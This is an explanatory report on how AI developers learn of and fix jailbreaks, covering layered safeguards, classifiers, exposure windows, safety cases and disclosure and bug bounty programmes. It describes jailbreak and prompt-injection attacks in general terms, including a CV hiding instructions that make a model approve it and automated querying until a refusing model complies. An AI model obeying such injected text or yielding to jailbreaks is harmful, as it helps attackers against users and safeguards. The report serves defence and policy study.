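# Finding AI jailbreaks in time: disclosure channels, bug bounties and traffic monitoring

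## Jailbreaks, safeguards and how developers learn of attacks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an artificial intelligence (AI) model to give help that its safeguards should block. The models are large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from misusing such a model. Some writers call a jailbreak a "bypass" or "safeguard bypass". Developers and governments worry most about jailbreaks that provide help with chemical or biological weapons, or with breaking into computer systems.

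No developer knows how to build a model that nobody can jailbreak. But developers can make jailbreaks laborious to find, and can learn of new ones early enough to fix them before they do much harm.

### What counts as a jailbreak

Someone planning a serious crime needs many accurate answers from a chatbot, and so needs a jailbreak that keeps working. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) calls such a method "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information". Davies works on jailbreaks at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the safeguards of leading models. A single rude reply embarrasses a chatbot's maker but is of little use to anyone. Some reliable tricks are harmless too. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it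 runs under, because Anthropic publishes those instructions anyway.

Jailbreaking also differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant's CV contains invisible text telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The recruiter is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the person typing is the attacker. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* credits the programmer Simon Willison with drawing the distinction in 2024, but notes that OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of security risks, groups the two together.

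Much of the process for reporting jailbreaks comes from software security, where some flaws can be fully fixed. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives SQL injection as an example. An attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and a badly built site runs them. Developers can prevent all such attacks by passing the site's own commands and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command, however it is worded.

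A language model has no such separation to enforce. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. A developer can add a filter for a known bad phrase, but David C, writing about prompt injection, points out that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack to get past it. This applies to jailbreaks with little change. A developer can block the wordings it has seen, and then similar ones, but can never be sure it has blocked them all.

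### The layers of protection

No single safeguard stops every attack, so developers combine several, an approach usually called defence in depth. For Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic lists four layers: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

Safety training, or refusal training, teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. A safety classifier is a separate AI system, usually a smaller one, that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges harmful. The Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of them. One reads what the user sends, and the other reads the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. They complement each other because getting something past the output classifier usually requires asking for it in a strange way, which the input classifier can catch. The researchers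 trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is and is not allowed. Under those rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making internationally banned chemicals.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Someone who keeps trying could still get through. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would be about 90%. Real attempts are not independent, and one success on one question is far from a reusable method. Still, the risk from repeated attempts explains why developers do not rely on classifiers alone.

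Developers can restrict who gets which model. Claude Mythos 5 is built on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and at launch Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners doing defensive security work.

Offline monitoring means reviewing use after the fact. It cannot stop the first harmful answer, but it can detect an attack that got through, and its checks can be more intensive because no user is waiting for a reply. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan pairs real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones that look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to allow this kind of review, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* admits that the policy has hurt the company with customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also uses the phrase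 "defence in depth" for its mix of model training, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

### The safety margin

A classifier has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction is not always clear. It is particularly hard to make in computer security, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups. The first is use it prohibits outright, such as writing ransomware. The second is high-risk work that professionals do with permission and criminals do without it, such as developing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The third is low-risk work that leans towards defence, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find. The fourth is plainly benign work, such as debugging.

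If the classifier blocked only clearly harmful requests, disguised ones would get through. So developers set it to also block some requests that are probably fine, which are called the safety margin. A wider margin blocks more harmful requests but also more innocent users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, a choice the company expected to annoy people.

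Developers can change what a safeguard blocks after launch. Anthropic has since adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that it blocks many fewer benign questions than it did at launch.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The margin also helps distinguish jailbreaks by how far they reach. Anthropic separates them into minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks. As a harmless example, a school's tutoring model might have safeguards meant to stop it from doing pupils' homework. As a precaution, its classifier might also block requests to explain certain methods, even though they are in the textbook.

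- A pupil finds an odd phrasing that gets the textbook method explained. This is a minor jailbreak: it has reached into the safety margin and no further.
- Another phrasing gets the tutor to solve quadratic equations outright, but works on nothing else. This is a narrow harmful jailbreak, since it unblocks one specific thing that the safeguards exist to prevent.
- A third pupil writes an opening paragraph that, pasted above any question in any subject, produces a full answer. This is a universal jailbreak.

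Universal jailbreaks cause the most concern because, as Davies notes, harmful projects take many exchanges with a model. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak can get help with one step of the project but not the next.

Testing for a universal jailbreak requires a working definition of "universal", and the definitions are strict. In its 2025 plan, Anthropic refers to "highly effective" universal jailbreaks, which draw out detailed and accurate answers to most questions within a domain. Testers of a later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), spent more than 1,700 hours on eight target questions. Nobody got answers to all eight as detailed as an unprotected model would give. That is strong evidence of a good defence, but somebody could still have got useful answers to several of the questions. The significance of a developer's announcement that testers found no universal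 jailbreak therefore depends on what would have counted as one.

Sorting jailbreaks into categories also involves judgement. Anthropic placed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30, 2026 in the minor category, including one that had led the US government to restrict access to the model.

### Why developers expect to be beaten

Anthropic wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. In its June 2026 statement, it also said that someone will likely find universal jailbreaks eventually. Outside evidence supports this view, and it matters more here because a company has an interest in lowering expectations of its own product.

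AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested, but the effort required had increased. An expert needed about 10 minutes and a publicly known technique to jailbreak one leading model, but more than seven hours and a newly invented attack for another released six months later. Both figures are for requests about biological misuse, which is among the best defended subjects. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biology and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. He says that expert hours are a rough measure, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

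Jailbreaks seem unlikely to become less of a problem as models get more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack and found almost no relation (an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness). Resistance depended mostly on how much money and effort a company put into its defences. The differences between companies' models fit that finding. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on July 29 by the non-profit FAR.AI, reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up under a test in which Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. But holding up in one test, at one budget, doesn't guarantee that a model will resist other attackers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), an essay published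 five days later and co-written by FAR.AI's chief executive, mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### Repair after release

Early discovery is worth paying for because a developer can repair a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the developer's own computers and that users reach over the internet. After the June 2026 finding, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The work took less than three weeks. However, the new classifier interrupts innocent coding and debugging more often.

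The UK government guidance *AI Insights* warns that language models are poorly suited to the overnight patching people expect of ordinary software, because training and testing take so long. Retraining the main model is slow, but a classifier sits outside it, so a developer can replace the classifier separately.

None of this works for an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that training produces and that define the model. AISI explains that anyone with a copy can cheaply strip out the refusal training and switch off any classifier, and that the developer cannot patch a model it no longer hosts. A jailbreak report can still help the developer improve its next model. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may help, though AISI calls the evidence for that early. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and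 Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in regulation.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Developers of hosted models learn of jailbreaks from five main sources.

- In red-teaming, the developer's staff and invited outsiders attack the model on purpose; for Fable 5 the attackers included the US government, AISI and private firms, and Anthropic put the total at thousands of hours.
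- Outside researchers report what they find unasked, though not always to the developer: Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 had reached the US government by June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release.
- Bug bounties pay for findings, and both OpenAI and Anthropic run them for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Traffic monitoring, the automated and human review of a deployed model's use, can turn up attacks that nobody has reported.
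- Some people simply post their jailbreaks in public, and the developer finds out along with everyone else, or contests the claim, as SecurityWeek reported Anthropic doing in the week Fable 5 came out.

Red-teaming can start before release. The other sources mostly bring news about a model that people, including attackers, are already using.

Software companies have handled outsiders' reports of flaws for decades, and AI developers have borrowed their terms. A disclosure programme is a standing channel for anyone to report a flaw, normally without payment. A bug bounty pays for reports that meet published conditions. Bounties date from the early 2000s. Google paid out $17 million in bounties in 2025, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that the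 NCSC and AISI suggested in September 2025 that bounties could do for AI safeguards what disclosure does for ordinary software.

Most software security researchers also follow a custom called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the developer privately and publishes only after a fix or after an agreed period, called an embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say embargoes traditionally last a few months. When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, which since 1988 has received reports, arranged fixes with the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. An embargo protects users only if no attacker finds the same flaw before the fix is ready.

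## What it means to find a jailbreak in time

A developer has found a jailbreak in time if the fix goes live before an attacker can use the jailbreak to do serious harm. On a strict reading, the fix must come before any attacker has used the jailbreak. On a looser reading, attackers may use it for a while, as long as it stops working before they finish what they set out to do. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on the looser reading. In *Safeguards in 2025+*, Davies (2025) considers noticing a jailbreak and training the model against it more tractable than preventing jailbreaks forever.

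### Six dates and the exposure window

Six dates matter in the history of a jailbreak.

- **Release:** the public, attackers included, can start using the model.
- **First attacker success:** someone with harmful aims gets the jailbreak to work.
- **First knowledge:** someone at the developer reads a report or an alert and realises that there may be a problem.
- **Confirmation:** the developer's staff reproduce the jailbreak.
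- **Fix live:** a change that should block the jailbreak is running for all users.
- **Fix tested:** someone has attacked the changed system, with the original method and variations on it, and the fix has held.

The exposure window runs from when an attacker first succeeds to when the fix is live. Suppose a developer releases a model on March 2, and an attacker gets a jailbreak working on March 12. The developer's staff learn of it from a forum post on March 30, confirm it on April 2, put a fix live on April 16 and finish testing on April 23. The window is 35 days long. The developer spends the first 18 days unaware of the jailbreak, the next three confirming it and the last 14 fixing it.

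The table shows how the window changes if one or two things go differently. The attacker still succeeds on March 12 in every row.

| What happens | Developer learns | Fix live | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | March 30 | April 16 | 35 days |
| A researcher reports the flaw on March 20 | March 20 | April 6 | 25 days |
| Monitoring raises an alert two days into the attack | March 14 | March 31 | 19 days |
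| Confirmation and repair take 7 days, not 17 | March 30 | April 6 | 25 days |
| A researcher reports the flaw on March 4 | March 4 | March 21 | 9 days |
| Report on March 4, and repair in 7 days | March 4 | March 11 | None |

Reports and alerts both shorten the time before the developer learns of a jailbreak, but an alert about an attacker's traffic can come only after the attack has begun, while a report can come earlier. The researcher's report came eight days before the attack but did not prevent it, because the fix took 17 days. Only the early report combined with the fast fix meets the strict standard.

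The developer often doesn't know when the window opened. It has to search old traffic for the first use, and it may already have deleted the records. If it keeps data for 30 days, as Anthropic does for Fable 5, the developer in the example could still find the March 12 attack when it learned of the problem on March 30, but not if it learned in late April.

The end of the window can be uncertain too. When AISI reported a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but according to The Decoder, AISI could not verify how well the final safeguards, which were live, worked. If a later test shows that a slightly reworded version of the jailbreak still works, the window never closed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra that September, describes regression testing, which means re-running jailbreaks from earlier rounds on new models to check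 that they have not started working again.

### A race between researchers and attackers

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how extra research effort improves the chance of finding a flaw before attackers do. Suppose researchers find a given flaw at a constant rate *r*, attackers find it at a constant rate *a*, and neither group's progress affects the other's. Researchers then find it first with probability *r*/(*r* + *a*). If researchers need 30 days on average and attackers need 60, *r* is twice *a* and the probability is 2/3. Doubling the research effort cuts the researchers' average to 15 days and raises the probability to 4/5.

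Finding a jailbreak a day before attackers do helps little if the fix takes weeks. To meet the strict standard, researchers must find it at least *d* days before attackers, where *d* is the time from the report to a live fix. The probability of that is *r*/(*r* + *a*) multiplied by e^(−*ad*), the chance that attackers find nothing during those *d* days. The next table applies this formula to the repair times in the March example, still assuming that attackers take an average of 60 days to find the jailbreak.

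| Researchers' average time to find the flaw | Fix takes 17 days | Fix takes 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 59% |
| 15 days | 60% | 71% |

On these numbers, cutting ten days from the repair time helps almost as much as doubling the research effort. A developer that pays for more reports without hiring anyone to act on them benefits less than the simple figure of 4/5 implies.

The assumptions favour the defenders in several ways. Finds are not independent, because researchers and attackers start from the same published techniques, and when one of those works on a new model, both sides can have it on the first day. AISI's ten-minute jailbreak relied on a technique of this kind. Finds also pass from one group to the other. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, point out that people with no harmful aims may find and share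 universal jailbreaks, which novices could then use to do harm. A working method that a hobbyist posts publicly should therefore be counted as a find for the attackers.

Attackers can also share jailbreaks, so if one member of a group finds a method, the others don't have to search for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

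A researcher's find also counts only once the developer knows about it. If half of the researchers who find a jailbreak stay silent, or half of their reports go unread, the rate of useful finds in the example falls to one per 60 days, and the researchers' chance of winning drops from 2/3 to 1/2. Sometimes somebody else learns of a jailbreak before the developer does. When the US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 in June 2026, its letter gave no details of the jailbreak behind the order. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence from the government and had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the decision.

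Researchers also have more than one flaw to find before attackers do. If a model has five, and researchers have a 2/3 chance of finding each one first, they find all five first only about 13% of the time. A fix that blocks a whole family of attacks is valuable partly because researchers no longer have to find each of those attacks first.

Finally, the model assumes that a fix ends the harm, but an attacker keeps any answers already obtained. A window of 35 days might be short enough to stop someone who needs months of help, but someone who needs a single answer succeeds as soon as the jailbreak works once.

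### How long it takes experts to break a model

AISI has published the best-known measurements of how hard jailbreaks are to find. It records how long an expert takes to find a universal attack that gets a model to comply with a high proportion of the harmful requests it was trained to refuse. For biological misuse, that time rose from ten minutes to seven hours. AISI cautions that the measure doesn't show how dangerous the answers are, because it leaves out whether they are accurate and whether a novice could use them.

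Companies also differed widely. Davies said in December 2025 that his team needed about 30 minutes for the latest models from some developers and about five hours for those from others.

The figures from 2026 mostly concern cyberattacks. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the model released in July, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, though it gives no single time. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

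The seven hours for biology and the six for hacking come from tests that differed in subject and in the testers' access, so they don't show that safeguards have stopped improving. For GPT-5.6, AISI could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and watch in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. In earlier joint work on biology, OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off certain protections so that testers could probe the others separately. Real attackers have none of this access, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer.

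However, a count of expert hours can leave out a lot of computer time. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated questions to a model that had at first refused, until it complied.

Automated search does not replace the experts, though. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours looking for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, the equivalent of running one A100 chip for about 80 years. It judged how useful an attack would be to a hacker by measuring how many cybersecurity tasks from the CyberGym benchmark the model could complete with the jailbreak in place. With the best attack from this search and blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With the safeguards used during internal testing, it solved 10%, and after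 further changes it solved none. OpenAI found and fixed this serious attack and tested the fix before release, but AISI's experts still found others.

Some researchers measure what a jailbreak costs in money instead of time. In FAR.AI's tests of four leading models, a reliable jailbreak cost from $58 to more than $14,000, assuming the attacker makes little effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that, for some models, real expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

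All of these figures are small compared with repair times. An expert who needs seven hours could succeed on the day of release, whereas Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 took most of three weeks. If attackers as a group need 60 days to find a flaw, as in the race above, that must be mainly because few people with the necessary skill are trying, and developers can't count on this lasting. Better safeguards reduce the number of capable attackers, but AISI's results give developers no reason to rely on them to keep a skilled attacker out for as long as a fix takes.

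### Response time as part of the safety argument

If skilled attackers can jailbreak a model within hours, the case for releasing it has to depend partly on what happens after a jailbreak. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below some limit. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

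The argument has three main steps. First, the developer promises to correct any dangerous deployment within one month of noticing that risk is rising towards the limit. Second, it continually tests its safeguards and forecasts the highest risk that could arise over the next month, even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. Third, it keeps the model available only while that forecast stays below the limit. The forecast must cover the time the developer needs to respond, so a developer that needs three months to fix things has to show that the next three months are safe.

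The researchers produce the forecast by treating safeguards as a delay. Suppose a novice needs 90 answers and would ask an unprotected model for three a day, finishing in 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice finishes on day 90, and many will have given up by then. In the paper's notation, a novice who makes *r* requests at *Q* a day and spends *E*(*r*) days on evasion has the same chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with safeguards as after *r*/*Q* days without them. The developer then averages that chance over how long novices are likely to persist, and multiplies it by the expected number of attempts a year and the damage each success would do.

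A universal jailbreak cuts *E*(*r*) to almost nothing. The researchers simulated this by having novices start their projects at random times and then making all the safeguards fail at once. Risk did not jump immediately, because the novices still had work to do. In their example, risk took three months to cross the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough. If that month starts only when the developer notices the failure, the developer has about two months to notice it. The 35-day window in the March example would fit easily within that time.

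The three-month figure depends on the model's assumptions, and the researchers call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They describe the one-month response as "arbitrary". The least convincing assumption is that news of a jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack or when they start. A method that spreads online could well attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and risk would then reach the limit sooner. The simulation also covers only novices, whereas OpenAI considers attackers including mid-tier nation states and cybercrime groups when it plans its cyber safeguards.

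The hypothetical developer is also quicker than real ones have been. It retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market when a novice could afford them. If repairs fail, it can restrict access to the model, as real developers can. Anthropic received the government's order on Fable 5 at 5:21pm and announced the same day that it was removing access for everyone. But Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and a developer with that view may hesitate to withdraw a model voluntarily.

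OpenAI's published reasoning for GPT-5.6 has a similar structure but no numbers. The company accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. It argues that a biological attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. Refusals and account bans would therefore slow attackers down. OpenAI also keeps a rapid response team for jailbreaks found after release. Its argument is weakened by the fact that some of AISI's jailbreaks worked throughout long agent tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. Against an attacker with one of those jailbreaks, account bans and the speed of the fix matter much more than refusals.

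Neither argument covers harm that comes quickly. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such cases open. They suggest that developers rehearse their response before release. Rehearsal could shorten a repair by days, but it would not help against an attacker who can cause the harm in an afternoon.

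## Where a jailbreak can be reported

A report shortens the exposure window only if the finder knows where to send it and someone at the developer reads it. Large software companies usually have a staffed channel for vulnerability reports. Channels for jailbreaks are newer, and several leading AI developers don't accept jailbreak reports through the programmes where a security researcher would look first.

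### The British proposal

In September 2025, the NCSC and UK AISI set out in *From bugs to bypasses* how developers could adapt software vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. Kate S, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, and Robert Kirk, a research scientist at AISI, wrote the proposal.

In *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, Rowe says the two bodies call an unpaid channel a Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programme and one that pays a Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme. They started from the NCSC's existing guidance on handling reports of software flaws. They also drew on AISI's experience as a judge in the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a contest in which outsiders attacked AI agents.

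The two bodies warned that a developer should have mature security management and a working disclosure process before it invites reports of jailbreaks, because otherwise its staff may mishandle them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they also expected triage, the sorting of reports by whether they are real and how urgent they are, to take considerable work. A developer that opens a channel without the staff to run it will learn of jailbreaks little sooner. The channel may even do harm, because someone who reports a jailbreak through it will reasonably assume that somebody is dealing with the problem.

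They advise the developer to define the scope clearly enough for participants to know what counts as success. The developer should also review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before launch, so that outsiders don't spend their time rediscovering them. It should make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID and providing tools to copy and share a conversation.

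Kate S and Kirk did not settle the harder questions of what incentives participants need, how public a programme should be, how companies should handle an attack that works on several of their models, or how to judge a jailbreak's severity when nobody knows where the model will be used. The same jailbreak might be harmless in a homework tutor with its own filters and serious in an agent that can run code.

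### Why jailbreaks fit software disclosure badly

Most software bugs can be reproduced by repeating the same input. A language model's output is partly random, so a jailbreak may work on one try and fail on the next. An employee who tests a report once and gets a refusal may close it as false.

One remedy is to set a minimum success rate. In its public Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI (2026) accepts a prompt injection that hijacks a victim's AI agent only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. Such a threshold spares triage staff from investigating flukes, but it would be a poor test for jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works one time in ten would fail it, even though someone who can retry freely would succeed within ten tries about 65% of the time, assuming the tries are independent.

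Someone reporting a software flaw normally names the version that contains it, and the fix arrives as a new version. But the developer of a hosted AI model can change a classifier at any time without changing the model's name. If a jailbreak stops working, its finder may not be able to tell whether the developer fixed it or the attempts failed by chance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also points out that machine-learning models are shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, so their flaws are harder to pin down, though they can be easy to exploit. The finder of a jailbreak therefore can't report a faulty line of code.

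Jailbreak reports differ from other security reports mainly in the kind of harm they describe. Security staff are used to reports showing that an attacker can read, alter or block something that belongs to somebody else. In a jailbreak, attackers use their own accounts, and the harm comes from what the model tells them. Few security teams have a chemist, but the developer needs one to assess a report about a chemical weapon, because someone has to judge whether the model's answer is accurate and would help an attacker.

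### The policies of 264 companies

Most companies have not written rules for reporting jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from product lists in nine AI categories compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched the main bounty platforms, search engines and security.txt files, which websites use to tell researchers where to report flaws, and found a policy or contact address for 168 companies. The other 96 companies, or 36%, had no visible channel.

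Only 48 companies, 18% of the sample, mentioned flaws specific to AI in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages, and their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement). One researcher then labelled the rest.

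Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaking, three (27%) accepted reports of it and eight refused them. Ten of 14 policies accepted reports of prompt injection, and nine of ten accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker steals a model by querying it. Companies seem most willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own property. But these counts are small, and if one company changed its policy on jailbreaks, the rate would move by nine percentage points. The sample also gives a travel site the same weight as the maker of a leading model.

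Of the companies that refused some kinds of AI report, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was to be expected from a model, and five said the results were hard to reproduce. Only two said a patch was impossible, including OpenAI, which described model security issues as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Piao and colleagues classed 115 companies as silent on AI, but one of them, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, had fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy never mentioned such attacks. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bounty programmes for other companies, have added AI categories to their submission forms, but a researcher can select one without knowing whether the company will accept the report.

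Another eight companies refused AI reports in their main programme but offered a separate form or email address for them, without rewards. Of the policies that mention AI, 65% give a concrete timeline for responding, but a timeline set for the main programme may not apply to reports sent through these separate channels.

The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and with academic papers on AI security. AI appeared in the policies later than in either. The earliest mention in any policy dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. The incident records go back to 2012, and academics had been asking whether machine learning could be secure since 2006. The first paper on stealing a model through its answers appeared in 2016, but no company explicitly accepted reports of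 such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

The paper finds a much shorter delay for jailbreaks and prompt injection. But part of the evidence is doubtful, because the paper dates Asana's first entry on prompt injection to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another, both well before the release of ChatGPT made such attacks a common topic. The comparison with incidents is also limited because the database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists notice a chatbot's offensive answer more readily than a security flaw that a company has quietly fixed.

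### What the leading developers accept

The survey's policy data end in August 2025, and several large developers have changed their terms since. The table lists the channels for reporting a jailbreak. An NDA (non-disclosure agreement) is a contract that forbids the signer from discussing the findings.

| Channel | Which jailbreaks | Who may report | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | None by default; rare exceptions | Researchers who apply | March 2026 |
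| OpenAI, Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Accepted researchers who sign an NDA | Mid-2026 |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | July 2026 |
| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Accepted researchers who sign an NDA | August 2026 |
| Anthropic, email address | Any | Anyone | May 2026 |
| Google, feedback inside products | Any | Any user | October 2025 |
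| SpaceX's AI division, email address | Any | Anyone | August 2026 |

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers abuse that falls outside ordinary security, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples are a model being rude or returning facts that anyone could find with a search engine, which few people would want a security team to spend time on. The program makes an exception for flaws that open a direct path to user harm and that OpenAI can address through "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A serious jailbreak easily meets the first condition, but the second is harder to show because the finder cannot see the safeguards and so can hardly know what would repair them. The announcement sets no deadline for OpenAI to reply to a report.

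OpenAI has replaced its occasional campaigns for biology with a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6. In August 2026 it had no such programme for hacking, although AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing that model. An independent researcher who found one would have had to hope that the exception applied.

Meta and Microsoft show that a company can welcome reports of AI flaws in general without welcoming jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues placed both among the most supportive companies in their sample. Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for flaws in AI systems and had revised its AI terms more often than any other company, mostly to adjust grading and reward amounts. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta explicitly excludes jailbreaks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting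 them. They do not discuss the policies of Microsoft or of any Chinese developer individually.

### Anthropic's open and closed channels

Anthropic has the most varied arrangements. Its main bug bounty covers its infrastructure and code. Under the terms of May 7, 2026, the bounty excludes jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to email to a separate address with enough detail for staff to reproduce them. The company promises to acknowledge bounty submissions within three business days, but the terms don't make clear whether this applies to emailed jailbreak reports.

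Anthropic also used to run an unpaid disclosure programme, which likewise excluded jailbreaks and referred people reporting them to the same address. That month Anthropic (2026) closed the programme to new reports and directed researchers to the bounty instead. The change left security researchers with one fewer form to choose from, but it did not help people reporting jailbreaks.

One published account suggests that people who write to the address may not always get a reply. ClawdBytes' *Cross Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (2026) describes a disclosure that got no reply from that address in 94 days, not even an automatic one. Anthropic's only human replies were two emails sent sixteen minutes apart on February 27, 2026. The first treated the report as feedback, and the second passed it to a security team. Nobody has verified this account, and the reported problem may not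 have been a jailbreak, so it is weak evidence about how the company handles serious jailbreaks.

Anthropic opened its cyber programme on HackerOne in July 2026, when it made Fable 5 available again. The model had been suspended for 19 days, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*. ThreatCluster calls the programme a bug bounty, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as unpaid. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies.

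The programme also follows the British advice about clear scope. In the same announcement, Anthropic listed the cyber tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should block and those they should allow, and published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks. A finder can check these before writing a report. For example, getting the model to debug ordinary code would not count for much, because Anthropic wants to allow that. By contrast, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that Anthropic grades submissions to its weapons bounty against criteria that participants cannot see.

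The two subjects were once treated more alike. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes an August 2024 programme in which Anthropic offered rewards for universal jailbreaks covering both weapons and cybersecurity. Only invited researchers could take part, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the later split. The US government had acted against Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak, so Anthropic needed to show that it could handle such reports. Although the timing fits, another plausible explanation is that details of a weapons jailbreak are more dangerous to circulate. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers responsibly publish security flaws, but nobody argues this about recipes for nerve agents.

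The danger of publication is a reason to restrict what finders publish, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would restrict who may report. In May 2025 the company offered a public form for submitting universal jailbreaks, and a submission succeeded if it got the model to answer a preset question about biological weapons. A company can offer an open form like this alongside a private bounty.

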